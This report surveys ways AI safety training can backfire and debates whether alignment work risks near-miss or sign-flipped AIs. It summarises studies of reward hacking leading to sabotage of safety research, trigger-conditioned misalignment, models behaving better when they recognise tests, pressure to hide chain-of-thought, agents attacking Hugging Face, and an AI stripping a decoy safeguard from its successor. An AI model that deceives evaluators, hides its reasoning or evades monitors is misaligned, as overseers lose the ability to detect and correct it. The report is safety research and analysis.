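Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. With the specific reward model, the judges did worse than chance. The figures for wrong outputs cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase isn't due to a different mix of questions.

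On these tasks, RLHF seems to have backfired. It brought almost no benefit and made people worse at catching mistakes, so somebody with ten minutes to check a program would have been better off with the older model. But the older model had already learned to imitate good answers, so the result doesn't show how RLHF compares with no training at all.

Wen and colleagues also ran RLHF with the true reward, which depended only on whether an answer or program was correct. The outputs became correct more often, and the rate at which judges accepted wrong ones rose far less than with the imperfect rewards. The damage therefore came mainly from rewarding outputs that looked right to people in a hurry, and a better training signal would have avoided much of it.

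These models were small even for 2024, and they hid incompetence rather than bad values. The programming result also depends on only ten judges and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). But the study also tested a detector that looks inside a model to find hidden faults. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a deliberately corrupted model but was hardly better than chance on the model trained with RLHF, which suggests that tools that work on planted faults may not work on unintended ones.

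### Safe in conversation, unsafe elsewhere

In Anthropic's study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025), researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training that it could pass by cheating. When the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research.

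The researchers then applied RLHF, using prompts that resembled ordinary conversations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reduced the misalignment rate on chat-like tests to zero. But in agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks with tools, up to 70 per cent of the earlier misalignment remained.

RLHF improved the model in both settings, but it could still have backfired for a developer who tested only conversations. Before RLHF, that developer would have seen that the model clearly needed more work. Afterwards, the same tests would have found no problems, even though the model still misbehaved on the tasks where it could do the most damage.

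MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies. Developers can stop the model from learning to cheat, make the RLHF prompts more varied, or use inoculation prompting, which here means telling the model during training that cheating is allowed. Inoculation reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has started using it to train its Claude models.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for the same pattern in models with emergent misalignment. They call it *conditional misalignment*, because the bad behaviour appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, and 65 per cent when the prompts resembled coding tasks. After further training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual open-ended questions. The rate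 was about ten times as high when an instruction asked for answers formatted as Python code, but at 0.41 per cent it was still low enough to satisfy most developers.

Tests that mixed good and bad examples make OpenAI's 75 per cent threshold for insecure code look less reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues found that even with 90 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. With the Python instruction, the rate was 25 per cent, and cutting the insecure code to 20 per cent of the data lowered it only to 22.3 per cent. A small amount of good data therefore removed nearly all the signs that a developer relying on the usual questions would have seen, while even a large amount left most of the fault.

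The trigger can also be a topic unrelated to code, such as fishing. The researchers trained another copy of GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. Its score on a standard test of truthfulness hadn't changed, and someone who didn't know about the fish recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

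Dubiński and colleagues also found one case in which an inoculated model behaved worse than the untreated one. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question had the same format as the 90 answers. Inoculation almost eliminated this in most training runs. But when the researchers put the inoculation instruction back, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent, and some instructions with the opposite meaning also raised it. The effect on broader misbehaviour was much smaller. The untreated model gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions 11 per cent of the time. The inoculated model did so 6 per cent of the time without the instruction and 13 per cent with it.

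Whether this counts as a backfire depends on how often users would come across a trigger. If the inoculated model gives misaligned answers 13 per cent of the time with a trigger and 6 per cent without, it does better on average than the untreated model unless a trigger appears in more than about 70 per cent of conversations. The researchers think the methods they tested can still be beneficial, as long as developers know that a clean test doesn't prove the fault has gone. They also found ways to weaken the triggers. GPT-4.1 did better when it learned from its own answers than from another model's, with 11.6 instead of 21.6 per cent misaligned answers in one experiment. Including the reasoning behind the answers in the training data helped too.

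*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model trained to resist attacks can be less safe than the model it came from, and cites an experiment on account deletion. A single example would refute the assumption that safety training never does harm, but it would not show that such training usually backfires.

### When models recognise a test

A model could also behave well in tests because it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had taught two OpenAI models to reason about rules against deception before acting, and then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as withholding information the user needed. The rate fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini.

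However, the trained models recognised more often that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that models behave better when they recognise a test. Part of the thirtyfold reduction may therefore not carry over to ordinary use. Even if the rate in ordinary use had only halved, the training would have prevented some harm. It would be worse than no training only if developers trusted the low test figure and dropped other precautions that prevented more harm than the training did.

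More recent evidence suggests that recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In a November 2026 study, two OpenAI researchers compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings more often in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned being in a test far less often there (4.6 to 23.5 per cent of cases, compared with 57.0 to 83.7 per cent in the test).

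A model's success depended on what it thought the test was for. When it correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. When it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, which would be a reason to ignore an unexpected warning, it succeeded only 22.8 per cent of the time. The test cases only roughly matched real ones, and six models are a small sample. Still, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing them.

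Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. If so, nobody can confidently estimate q, the chance of noticing a fault after training.

### Hidden reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. Penalising a model for such reasoning can teach it to hide the reasoning instead of abandoning it. Developers would then lose a particularly useful warning, because the reasoning may reveal a plan before the model acts on it.

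OpenAI addressed the problem in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines from September 2026. It recommended that the automated graders scoring a model during reinforcement learning should not be able to see its chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Separate monitors can still read it.

The rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI had earlier disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought during part of the training of several recent models. It found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less informative, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with this analysis. These findings are reassuring about occasional mistakes, but they don't show that a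 company could safely grade the reasoning on purpose.

### The argument for withholding safety

A safety technique can make a later failure worse by hiding a fault, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's argument about the doomed rock climber doesn't require anything to be hidden. They call its three premises *Certain Failure*, *Getting Worse* (a more powerful AI does more damage when it first fails) and *Comparison* (safety measures make AI more powerful by the time it fails). By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. In a more careful version, the last two premises concern only what one should expect, and a fourth, *Common Decency*, adds that if you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

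The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments or locking a door, because the risks of infection and burglary don't grow while those precautions are in place.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. *Optimists* reject Certain Failure because they expect safety to improve faster than danger. They need to show more than that safety measures make disasters rarer, because AI becomes more powerful during the longer wait for the next disaster. Cappelen and colleagues think safety is unlikely to stay ahead for three reasons. It depends on fallible people and devices. It needs ever greater precision, while almost any use of great power can do damage. And even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough for a disaster.

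*Mitigators* reject Getting Worse. They accept that the climber will fall and want to put a net under her. Cappelen and colleagues reply that mitigation meets the same obstacles, and that it can do harm by making the time of failure less predictable. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number of years before failure, so that a failure in year 10 would do 100 units of damage. If mitigation makes failure equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average date is still year 10, but the expected damage rises to 125 units. Cappelen and colleagues do accept ordinary mitigation, such as an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to spread. They also concede that their argument doesn't apply to some measures. For example, handles fixed to the cliff would let the climber get higher, but she could also grab them to slow her fall.

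*Holists* think the argument puts too much weight on the first failure. Some hope that a serious failure would teach people more than a minor one, and others that the benefits of AI outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues answer that the reasoning about one climb applies equally to the next, and that powerful AI could bring terrible things as easily as good ones. A third group points out that preventing small disasters is worthwhile even if a large one is coming. If a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, saving the village makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but it still saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues agree that such cases are complicated, but reply that the destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself, and that safe-looking AI might attract more money and so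 make the final disaster come sooner.

### Does a failure have to happen?

The argument depends heavily on the premise Certain Failure. If failure is certain with or without safety measures, any increase in the expected damage makes them a bad idea. If failure isn't certain, then as with value training, safety measures backfire only if they increase the damage by a larger factor than they reduce the probability of failure.

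A limit on human reliability doesn't make failure certain within any given period. If the risk never fell below 1 per cent a year, the chance of a failure within a century would be about 63 per cent, and it would approach certainty only over much longer periods. If the risk started at 10 per cent and halved every year, the chance that a failure ever happens would be only about 19 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to doubt that the risk will fall so quickly, but they don't prove that it can't. They leave for further work the possibility that people could stop building more powerful systems.

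The premise Getting Worse depends on how an early failure affects later ones. The climber's broken bones end her climb. But if an early AI disaster didn't stop or slow the development of AI, withholding safety measures would add a smaller disaster to the larger one, as in the case of the village. The premise is also weaker if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that going higher makes no difference to a climber already at a fatal height. They think AI may be different because it could torture people forever instead of killing them. So once an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, their argument depends on there being possible outcomes worse than extinction.

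Small failures do sometimes lead people to slow down. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model made for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had missed. The company suspended access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It responded more strongly after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and made isolation and monitoring stricter. Both pauses were temporary, and both events were far below the threshold of 10,000 deaths. They support the idea that early failures are useful, but they also show that a developer can learn from failures in limited trials without leaving out safety measures.

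The comparison with chalk fits some safety measures better than others. Chalk only helps the climber up, whereas some AI safety measures also hold a system back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that its safety requirements slow the release of new models. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI gains ten units of power a year without such requirements and fails after three years, at 30 units. With them, it gains four units a year and fails after six years, at 24. The failure comes later, and the system is weaker when it fails. But OpenAI adds that the requirements give it "greater confidence to safely move forward". If that confidence leads it to build systems it would otherwise have considered too dangerous, the requirements would act like chalk, helping AI reach greater power before it fails.

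## How likely is a near miss, and does it count against alignment work?

Nobody knows how likely a near miss is. The people who have argued about it, mostly in essays and forum discussions, compare scenarios and rarely give probabilities. Some think ordinary alignment work could do more harm than good, at least if the main aim is to prevent suffering. Sceptics reply that failed attempts would usually kill everyone or produce a system that doesn't work, so a worse outcome is unlikely. Whether near misses count against alignment work also depends on how much good a fully aligned AI would do, so people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether to do the research.

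### Tomasik's curve

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik draws a curve in which the risk of a near miss peaks somewhere between no alignment research and perfect alignment research. If nobody did any, he assumes, the result would be something like a paperclip maximiser, and the risk of a near miss would be basically zero because nobody had pointed the AI towards human values. If the research were perfect, the AI would be fully aligned and there would again be no near miss. The curve has the same shape as the Laffer curve in economics, which shows that an income tax raises nothing at a rate of zero, hardly anything at 100 per cent because few people would work for nothing, and the most somewhere in between.

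A little more research therefore increases the risk of a near miss on the left of the peak and reduces it on the right. Tomasik doesn't say which side humanity is on. He also warns that the curve shows only the risk of near misses. Someone could accept the curve and still want more research at every point on it, because research might also prevent other disasters and make a happy future more likely.

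The left end of the curve may be wrong. MichaelStJules (2021) raised a similar worry on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks more than it increases them?*, and one commenter compared alignment to darts. The bullseye is the future that people want. Other parts of the board have very negative scores, because an AI that wants something vaguely like what its programmers intended might cause vast suffering. An AI that misses the board altogether, such as a paperclip maximiser, scores zero. If developers would otherwise miss the board, slightly better aim could make things worse. But the commenter expected developers to hit the board even without help from altruists, because they would try to build AIs with a human-like notion of suffering. Better aim would then bring the dart closer to the bullseye.

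MichaelStJules liked the analogy but was not convinced, because even among AIs that hit the board, one closer to human values might take more interest in creating sentient beings, some of whom could suffer, and might be more likely to come into conflict with other agents. What language models learn about people in pretraining partly supports the commenter who made the analogy. But a model can know what people care about without having a goal about it, so this doesn't show that a powerful AI would hit the board by default.

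### One in a million

Tomasik also calculates when opposing suffering could increase it. He supposes that the future will contain, on average, one millionth as much suffering as it could. If the maximum is a million units, the expected amount is 1 unit, and people who oppose suffering could remove at most that unit. But if their values end up in an AI and a sign flip reverses them, the AI will create all million units. A two-in-a-million chance of this adds 2 units of expected suffering, more than the 1 unit those values could remove. So if the chance of a sign flip is above one in a million, someone who wants less suffering should prefer a world in which nobody opposed it.

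The figure of one millionth is an example, not an estimate, and the threshold moves with it. If the expected future held a thousandth of the possible suffering, the chance of a sign flip would have to exceed one in a thousand. The calculation also assumes that the reversed AI reaches the very worst outcome. If the AI had only a rough copy of human values, reversing it might produce a thousandth of the maximum, and this too would raise the threshold to one in a thousand. In general, the risk outweighs the benefit if

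p × s > d

where p is the chance of a sign flip, s is the share of the possible suffering it would produce, and d is the share that the future would otherwise contain.

The word "otherwise" also causes a problem. An average over all possible futures includes those with a sign flip, so if the chance of a full sign flip were ten in a million, the average would be at least ten millionths of the maximum, not one millionth. The calculation is therefore consistent only if its baseline is a future in which nobody's opposition to suffering could end up reversed in an AI. Nobody can choose that future, because many people already oppose suffering. A campaigner can only add a little to existing concern, and would need to know how much this increases the chance or severity of a sign flip.

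Finally, the calculation counts only suffering. A classical utilitarian would also count the happiness that an AI with good values might create. If the best possible future is as good as the worst is bad, trying to give an AI good values is worthwhile roughly whenever success is more likely than a sign flip.

Tomasik calls his calculation simplistic and is unsure whether concern for suffering does harm overall. He suspects that its effect is quite positive, at least among people who can research these questions further, and that wider concern in society helps produce more of these people. He is less sure that anyone should try to build concern for suffering into an AI.

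He is equally unsure whether near-miss AIs are worse than the alternatives. Many of them would have more scruples about causing agony than a paperclip maximiser, and they might also misunderstand what sentience is and create vastly less of it than a fully aligned AI would. If human nature is not wholly benevolent, full alignment could then involve more suffering than a near miss.

### A break-even point

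A simple model, made up for this report, illustrates how these considerations fit together. In the model, developers have to get an AI to aim at human values at all, and they have to get the details right. Suppose they succeed at each with probability x, which rises with better research. Let D be the harm done by an AI that doesn't aim at human values, N the harm done by a near miss, and G the benefit of full success.

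| Outcome | Chance | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No aim at human values | 1 − x | −D |
| Near miss | x(1 − x) | −N |
| Full success | x² | G |

The chance of a near miss is zero when x is 0 or 1 and peaks at 25 per cent when x is 0.5, so it has the same shape as Tomasik's curve. The expected value of the future is

V(x) = −D(1 − x) − N·x(1 − x) + G·x²

With no alignment work, x is 0 and the value is −D. The gain over this baseline is x[(N + G)x − (N − D)], which is negative when x is between 0 and (N − D)/(N + G), so partial success in that range is worse than no alignment work.

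| Harm of no aim, D | Harm of near miss, N | Benefit of success, G | Partial work beats none when x is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

If a near miss is ten times as bad as an indifferent AI and full success only avoids harm, developers need a 90 per cent chance of clearing each hurdle for trying to be better than not trying. If full success is instead 100 times as good as an indifferent AI is bad, they need only about 8 per cent. If a near miss is no worse than an indifferent AI, trying is never worse than not trying.

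A developer below the break-even point may still have reason to continue. The expected value is lowest at half the break-even level and rises from there. With D = 1, N = 10 and G = 0, it is −2.8 at x = 0.6, far worse than the −1 for no research, but raising x to 0.7 improves it to −2.4. More research is therefore still the better choice if nobody is going to return to x = 0 by giving up the attempt to make AI care about people.

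The two hurdles need not be equally hard. If developers clear the first with probability a and the second with probability b, the difference from the baseline becomes a[(N + G)b − (N − D)]. The break-even level is the same as before, but it now applies only to b, the chance of getting human values right once the AI aims at them. A higher a magnifies the result, good or bad. The dart-playing commenter in effect claimed that a is already close to 1. If so, research that raises b can only help. Research that raises only a, by making AIs care about people without making them better at getting human values right, does harm whenever b is below the break-even level.

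The model's biggest simplification is to give all near misses the same harm, N. Real ones could range from a very good but slightly dull future to a universe full of torment. If 999 out of 1,000 near misses were harmless and the other did 10,000 units of harm, the average would still be 10.

### Where moral views come in

Some of the disagreement about D, N and G is factual, but much of it is moral. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes several moral views that would lead to different values for these quantities.

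For a classical utilitarian, a universe full of happy people is immensely valuable, so G is large and even a small chance of success justifies the attempt, unless N is even larger. Other people think suffering matters more than happiness. If each unit of suffering counts ten times as much, the case with D = 1, N = 10 and G = 100 becomes D = 10, N = 100 and G = 100, and the break-even level rises from 0.08 to 0.45. On *lexical* views, no amount of happiness can make up for certain forms of suffering, so G doesn't affect the break-even level, which is 0.90 again.

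Many people hold the more moderate view that creating a miserable person is bad but creating a happy person is at best neutral. Philosophers call this the Asymmetry. Someone who holds it would not count trillions of happy future people towards G, but could still count the benefits for everyone alive today.

People also disagree about D. *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*, a forum post on whether the future will be good or bad if humanity survives, led to a long discussion of whether AIs competing for resources could suffer. One reader thought they probably couldn't unless somebody intended it, because an AI that can work out for itself that it needs to survive gains no obvious further advantage from feeling pain. Another replied that harsh competition works much like evolution, which produced pain, and gave some moral weight to any computation organised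 like an agent. If the first reader is right, an indifferent AI might cause no suffering at all. D would then be zero for someone who counts only suffering. G would also be zero, so any attempt that wasn't certain to succeed would make things worse in expectation.

D could be negative, meaning that unaligned AI would be good. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that total utilitarians, who add up everyone's welfare, have no reason to care whether the beings with welfare share human preferences. They should instead care whether unaligned AIs would be less conscious than aligned ones, or create less consciousness, and the essay finds no clear answer. It tentatively concludes that the value of alignment work is very uncertain on this view, even without near misses.

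Another online exchange contains some of the few numerical estimates in this debate. One writer guessed, with very little confidence, that a universe run by misaligned AI would be worth about a ninth as much as one run according to the writer's own values, and that a universe run by humanity would be worth about two thirds as much. Another writer's best guess was that the AI's universe would have negative value, partly because of suffering.

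G is uncertain because an AI can only be as good as the values it receives. DiGiovanni thinks an AI aligned with present-day people might spread sentient life through space without doing much about the suffering in it. If this made full success worse than an indifferent AI, no level of x would justify alignment work. In the discussion of *Considerations on interaction*, a commenter called steven0461 was more hopeful, because he thought most bad human values come from mistakes in reasoning about the world and morality, which people could correct by reflecting more. Others doubted that people would want to correct them, since believers might ask their AIs to lock in their beliefs to impress their own group, much as people in the past avoided talking to heretics. Another reader asked whether good values might also rest on mistakes.

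### Is alignment work robustly good?

DiGiovanni starts with a reason to support alignment work. Successful alignment would make it less likely that an uncontrolled AI causes suffering as a by-product or starts conflicts with other AIs, and it would give people time to think carefully before they settle space.

However, DiGiovanni lists three ways a little more alignment could increase s-risks. People's values may not protect digital minds, as described above. A cruel ruler could use alignment techniques to keep control of a powerful AI. And an AI with nearly correct values could be a near miss. DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks, meaning good across a wide range of plausible assumptions. This is a much weaker claim than saying that alignment work does harm. It concerns only s-risks, so someone who also wants to prevent extinction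 could accept it and continue the research. DiGiovanni also considers the worst s-risks much less likely than human extinction.

MichaelStJules begins with a trade-off. Safety work that reduces some s-risks may also prevent extinction, and some of the futures in which AI kills everyone would involve little suffering, because the AI's goals don't involve minds. Preventing such a future keeps open others that could be better or far worse. In the discussion, he said the right attitude to research on value learning, in which an AI infers what people want, is "complex cluelessness". There are substantial reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and he saw no justified way to settle on a single set of probabilities for weighing them. Different reasonable assumptions can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the research is good on balance. He was interested in spreading effort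 over several projects whose risks might offset each other.

The dart-playing commenter found this too pessimistic and compared safety research to preparing for a new board game. One team studies the rulebook for an hour before the game, while the other throws it away and watches television. Some of the first team's ideas may be counterproductive, but most people would still bet on that team. Likewise, it seems clearly better for somebody to think about what happens if a programmer makes a sign error than for nobody to. MichaelStJules agreed that learning about sign errors had been useful to him, but said it had mainly made him less certain about nearly every other project.

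By the end, the commenter and MichaelStJules agreed that some safety research is helpful or at worst harmless on any plausible view, and that other research involves real trade-offs. The commenter put most technical work in the first group, while MichaelStJules thought most of it belonged in the second. This disagreement is more useful than one about whether "alignment" as a whole is good, because people can examine one project at a time. The board game analogy is weaker for value learning than for the study of sign errors. The worry about near misses is that an AI that knows what people value could do worse than one that doesn't, whereas knowing the rules of a game is unlikely to make a team play worse.

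A reply under *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more* makes a different case for safety work. Preventing disasters makes humanity more likely to reach a Long Reflection, a period in which people think through their values before making irreversible decisions. That could be valuable even to someone who cares only about suffering. The writer, who works on AI safety, admits that people in the field are probably biased towards believing their work does good. DiGiovanni discusses a similar argument from MacAskill, who thinks that avoiding extinction preserves humanity's options. The objection is that humanity also loses its options in most futures with s-risks. Survival only helps if people remain in control and use it to reflect. Once separate civilisations have settled distant parts of space, it may be too late for them to coordinate.

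Alignment work could also backfire without a near miss if safer systems encourage developers to take bigger risks, as *Notes on risk compensation* argues.

### Would a failed attempt get that close?

Sceptics mainly object that most failures wouldn't be near misses. In the discussion of *Considerations on interaction*, one commenter described two typical ways for an alignment attempt to fail. The AI might pursue a proxy such as its own reward signal, and keep the signal going for ever instead of doing what people asked. Or training might produce an internal optimiser with its own goals, which would probably be completely alien. Neither outcome is likely to include any people, because a "person" is fairly complicated to specify and nothing would reliably tie the AI's goal to that concept. In the break-even model, these failures belong with the indifferent AI, and most of what looks like partial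 success is failure at the first step.

Another commenter disagreed, and thought that the most likely future in which people survive is one where a single AI takes control after a near miss and causes great suffering. He argued that perfect alignment is a tiny target, surrounded by a region in which an AI cares enough to keep people alive but shuts them out of something important. Human values have many aspects, and losing one or two could make life bad.

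The sceptic answered with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect is known. People would certainly survive an aligned AI and would rarely survive a misaligned one, so if they do survive, the AI is probably aligned. Take two examples with invented figures. If alignment succeeds 20 per cent of the time and people survive 5 per cent of the failures, they survive in 20 + 4 = 24 per cent of all cases, and the AI is misaligned in only a sixth of those. But if alignment succeeds 1 per cent of the time and people survive 10 per cent of the failures, the AI is misaligned in about 91 per cent of the cases in which people survive. The two commenters recognised that their real disagreement was over how likely full alignment is. One thought the chance was "not that low", and the other thought it was extremely low.

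Neither argument settles whether near misses count against alignment work. Even in the second example, people survive a misaligned AI in only about 10 per cent of all cases, and some of those might be much better than extinction. Losing humour or privacy would be terrible, but most people would probably still want to live in a world without them. But a near miss doesn't require anyone alive today to survive. An AI with the goal of creating happy beings could kill everyone to make room for them and then fail to make them happy. Counting only the futures in which humanity survives would miss this case.

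Sceptics also expect many serious mistakes to do no harm because the system won't work. One LessWrong comment on sign errors argued that a serious flaw in an advanced AI would most likely make it useless, and next most likely make it misbehave so obviously that nobody would release it. Elsewhere, a reader asked for a more realistic example of partial alignment leading to an s-risk than SignFlip or MisconfiguredMinds, one that might plausibly happen if researchers did 95 per cent of the necessary work. The request is fair, because the theorems about catastrophic proxies show that an error can be too rare for random testing to find, but not that ordinary training would produce it.

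A complete reversal would be particularly hard to miss. One participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that it would have to get past every automatic check and every person monitoring the training. Another replied that serious accidents in complex systems often happen because every safeguard sometimes fails, and occasionally they all fail at once. Computing power is expensive, so developers have a reason to train models through the night, and a system that learned quickly enough could do damage while its operator took a short break. An AI could also realise it was being tested and behave well until its release.

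Using several checks reduces the risk much more if they fail independently. If five independent checks each miss a sign error one time in a hundred, all five will miss it one time in ten billion, far below Tomasik's threshold of one in a million. But if all five rely on the same test environment and the AI recognises it, they could fail together about as often as one does, and the risk would be far above the threshold. Even then, a developer would first have to make the error, and the AI would have to be clever enough to hide it. The first participant thought that a reversed AI could hide only if the sign flipped late in training, and came to worry more about errors after release. For example, a programmer might change the meaning of a database setting without updating every program that reads it. A system that was still learning might then start minimising what it was supposed to maximise.

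An AI that understands people would presumably know that they hadn't meant to ask for torment. Tomasik agrees that it would eventually understand their intentions, but it might not care about them. The objection that people would notice the mistake is also much weaker for subtler errors. A slightly wrong idea of happiness might have no visible effect until an AI started to build minds. Such an error is easier to miss than a sign flip but would probably cause far less suffering, so subtler errors could make near misses more common but less severe on average.

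### A recent version of the dispute

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people who already exist. They will all die eventually, and superintelligence might greatly extend their lives, so he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He sets aside simulation hypotheses and other "arcane considerations".

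One reader objected that an AI could also do something worse than kill everyone, such as keep large numbers of people in servitude from which they could never escape, and that many near misses would typically end like this. Others thought Bostrom had left out s-risks on purpose because he regarded them as arcane. Leaving them out can change the result. Suppose someone expects to live another 40 years, and superintelligence offers a 5 per cent chance of 1,000 good years and a 95 per cent chance of immediate death. The expected gain is 50 good years, so the gamble looks slightly better than ordinary life. If 2 of those 95 percentage points instead stand for 1,000 years as bad as the others are good, the expected value falls to 30 years, and refusing becomes the better choice. (These are again invented figures.)

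The reader's main example was an AI that powerful people align with themselves and use to rule over everyone else forever. Gloor would class this as controlled AI gone bad, since the AI has exactly the goals its controllers wanted. Better alignment techniques might make it more likely, as DiGiovanni warns in the case of cruel rulers. Another participant replied that masters have no economic reason to keep servants once machines do everything better, and that merely selfish rulers might let everyone live in luxury because it would cost them almost nothing. The reader answered that powerful people want to feel dominant, whether or not they profit from it. Neither gave a probability. A third commenter guessed that nobody could know the outcome in advance, because it would depend heavily on the character of the people in charge.

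## Which designs would fail worst, and which would fail safely?

An AI that had a detailed description of everything people value and tried to maximise it would probably fail worst, because a mistake could turn it against those things. An AI with a narrow task, or one that doesn't distinguish death from worse fates, might still kill everyone, but it would have little reason to do anything crueller. Researchers have proposed safeguards in case alignment fails, such as decoy goals, backup goals and limits on how hard an AI optimises. Most are still only theoretical, and all have drawbacks.

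### Keeping a distance from the worst outcomes

Under Yudkowsky's principle of *separation from hyperexistential risk*, designers should keep an AI's design far from any design whose outcome would be worse than quick death for everyone. It is far enough away if no simple mistake could turn it into such a design.

Yudkowsky doesn't ask designers to keep an AI as far from causing ordinary extinction as from causing fates worse than death, because he thinks they can't. Any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it if its internal limits failed. Similarly, a calculator that gives 34 for 17 + 17 is very close in design to one that gives −34, and engineers just try to prevent the error. But fates worse than death are a much narrower set of outcomes, so designers can stay well away from all of them. Yudkowsky thinks this is worth doing even if the probability of such a fate is already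 tiny.

He imagines that designers could write humanity's exact value function, V, into an early AI, and gives two reasons not to. One is the risk of a sign flip. The other is extortion, because the state with the lowest V is also the most effective threat against the AI. Giving the AI V could therefore make somebody more likely to bring that state about.

Extortion could lead to disaster even if the AI worked perfectly, with the right values and an intact memory, because a different agent would do the harm after the AI refused to give in. Error-correcting memory would not help. Although an extortionist could learn what people fear without reading V, by asking them or studying history, threatening to torture people is useful only against someone who cares about them. An AI that cared only about its own narrow task would have no reason to comply.

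### A decoy at the bottom of the scale

Yudkowsky then considers an apparently easy repair. Designers could give the AI the value function

U = V + W

where W makes some harmless event the worst thing that could possibly happen. His example is a piece of paper with a particular long code written on it, which nobody would ever write by chance. The table gives invented scores for three possible worlds. The bold figure in each of the last three columns marks the world the AI would choose.

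| World | V | W | U = V + W | All of U reversed | Only V reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 100 | 0 | **100** | −100 | −100 |
| Nothing but sheets of the paper | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | **1,000** | −1,000 |
| As much torment as possible | −100 | 0 | −100 | 100 | **100** |

With the correct signs, the AI aims for a flourishing world and never makes the paper. If an error reverses all of U, the AI fills the universe with the paper instead of torment. Everybody dies, but the result is no worse than a universe filled with paperclips. An extortionist would also threaten to make the paper.

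The decoy works only if W keeps falling as the number of sheets rises. If W counted only the first sheet, a reversed AI could make that sheet and use the rest of the universe for torment.

Yudkowsky rejects this repair because the AI would have a reason to undo it. Nobody would make the paper unless U contained W, and then only through a sign error or extortion. An AI designing its successor would see that leaving out W removes both dangers. By the scores in the table, it would even prefer a successor that might fill the universe with torment (−100) to one that might fill it with paper (−1,000). It would therefore give its successor V alone, which would remove the protection.

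He proposes fixing the patch by choosing an event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. A successor without W would let such events happen, which gives the AI a reason to keep W. The event must also be easy to prevent, and W's weight must be low enough that the AI doesn't neglect V to prevent the event.

That reason may well be too weak. Suppose the event would happen 1,000 times naturally, and a reversed successor would make it happen a billion billion times. If every occurrence counts equally, the AI does better by deleting W if it thinks the chance of a reversal is above roughly one in a million billion. Designers could give the first few occurrences much more weight than later ones, but a reversed AI would then have less reason to keep producing them, so the decoy would be weaker.

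In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann doesn't think the problem is insurmountable. The AI could commit itself to keeping its new values, for example by caring about them for their own sake. He admits nobody knows how to implement this well. Preventing the AI from ever changing its goals could also block changes that turn out to be necessary for other reasons.

A later objection, from an online discussion of sign errors, applies even if the AI keeps W. An error that reverses only V leads to torment, because the AI still avoids the paper (see the last column of the table). Such partial reversals are realistic, because the 2019 bug at OpenAI reversed the effect of the human ratings but not that of the penalty for incoherent text. The decoy also adds a new danger, since an error that reversed only W would make an AI with otherwise perfect values fill the universe with paper.

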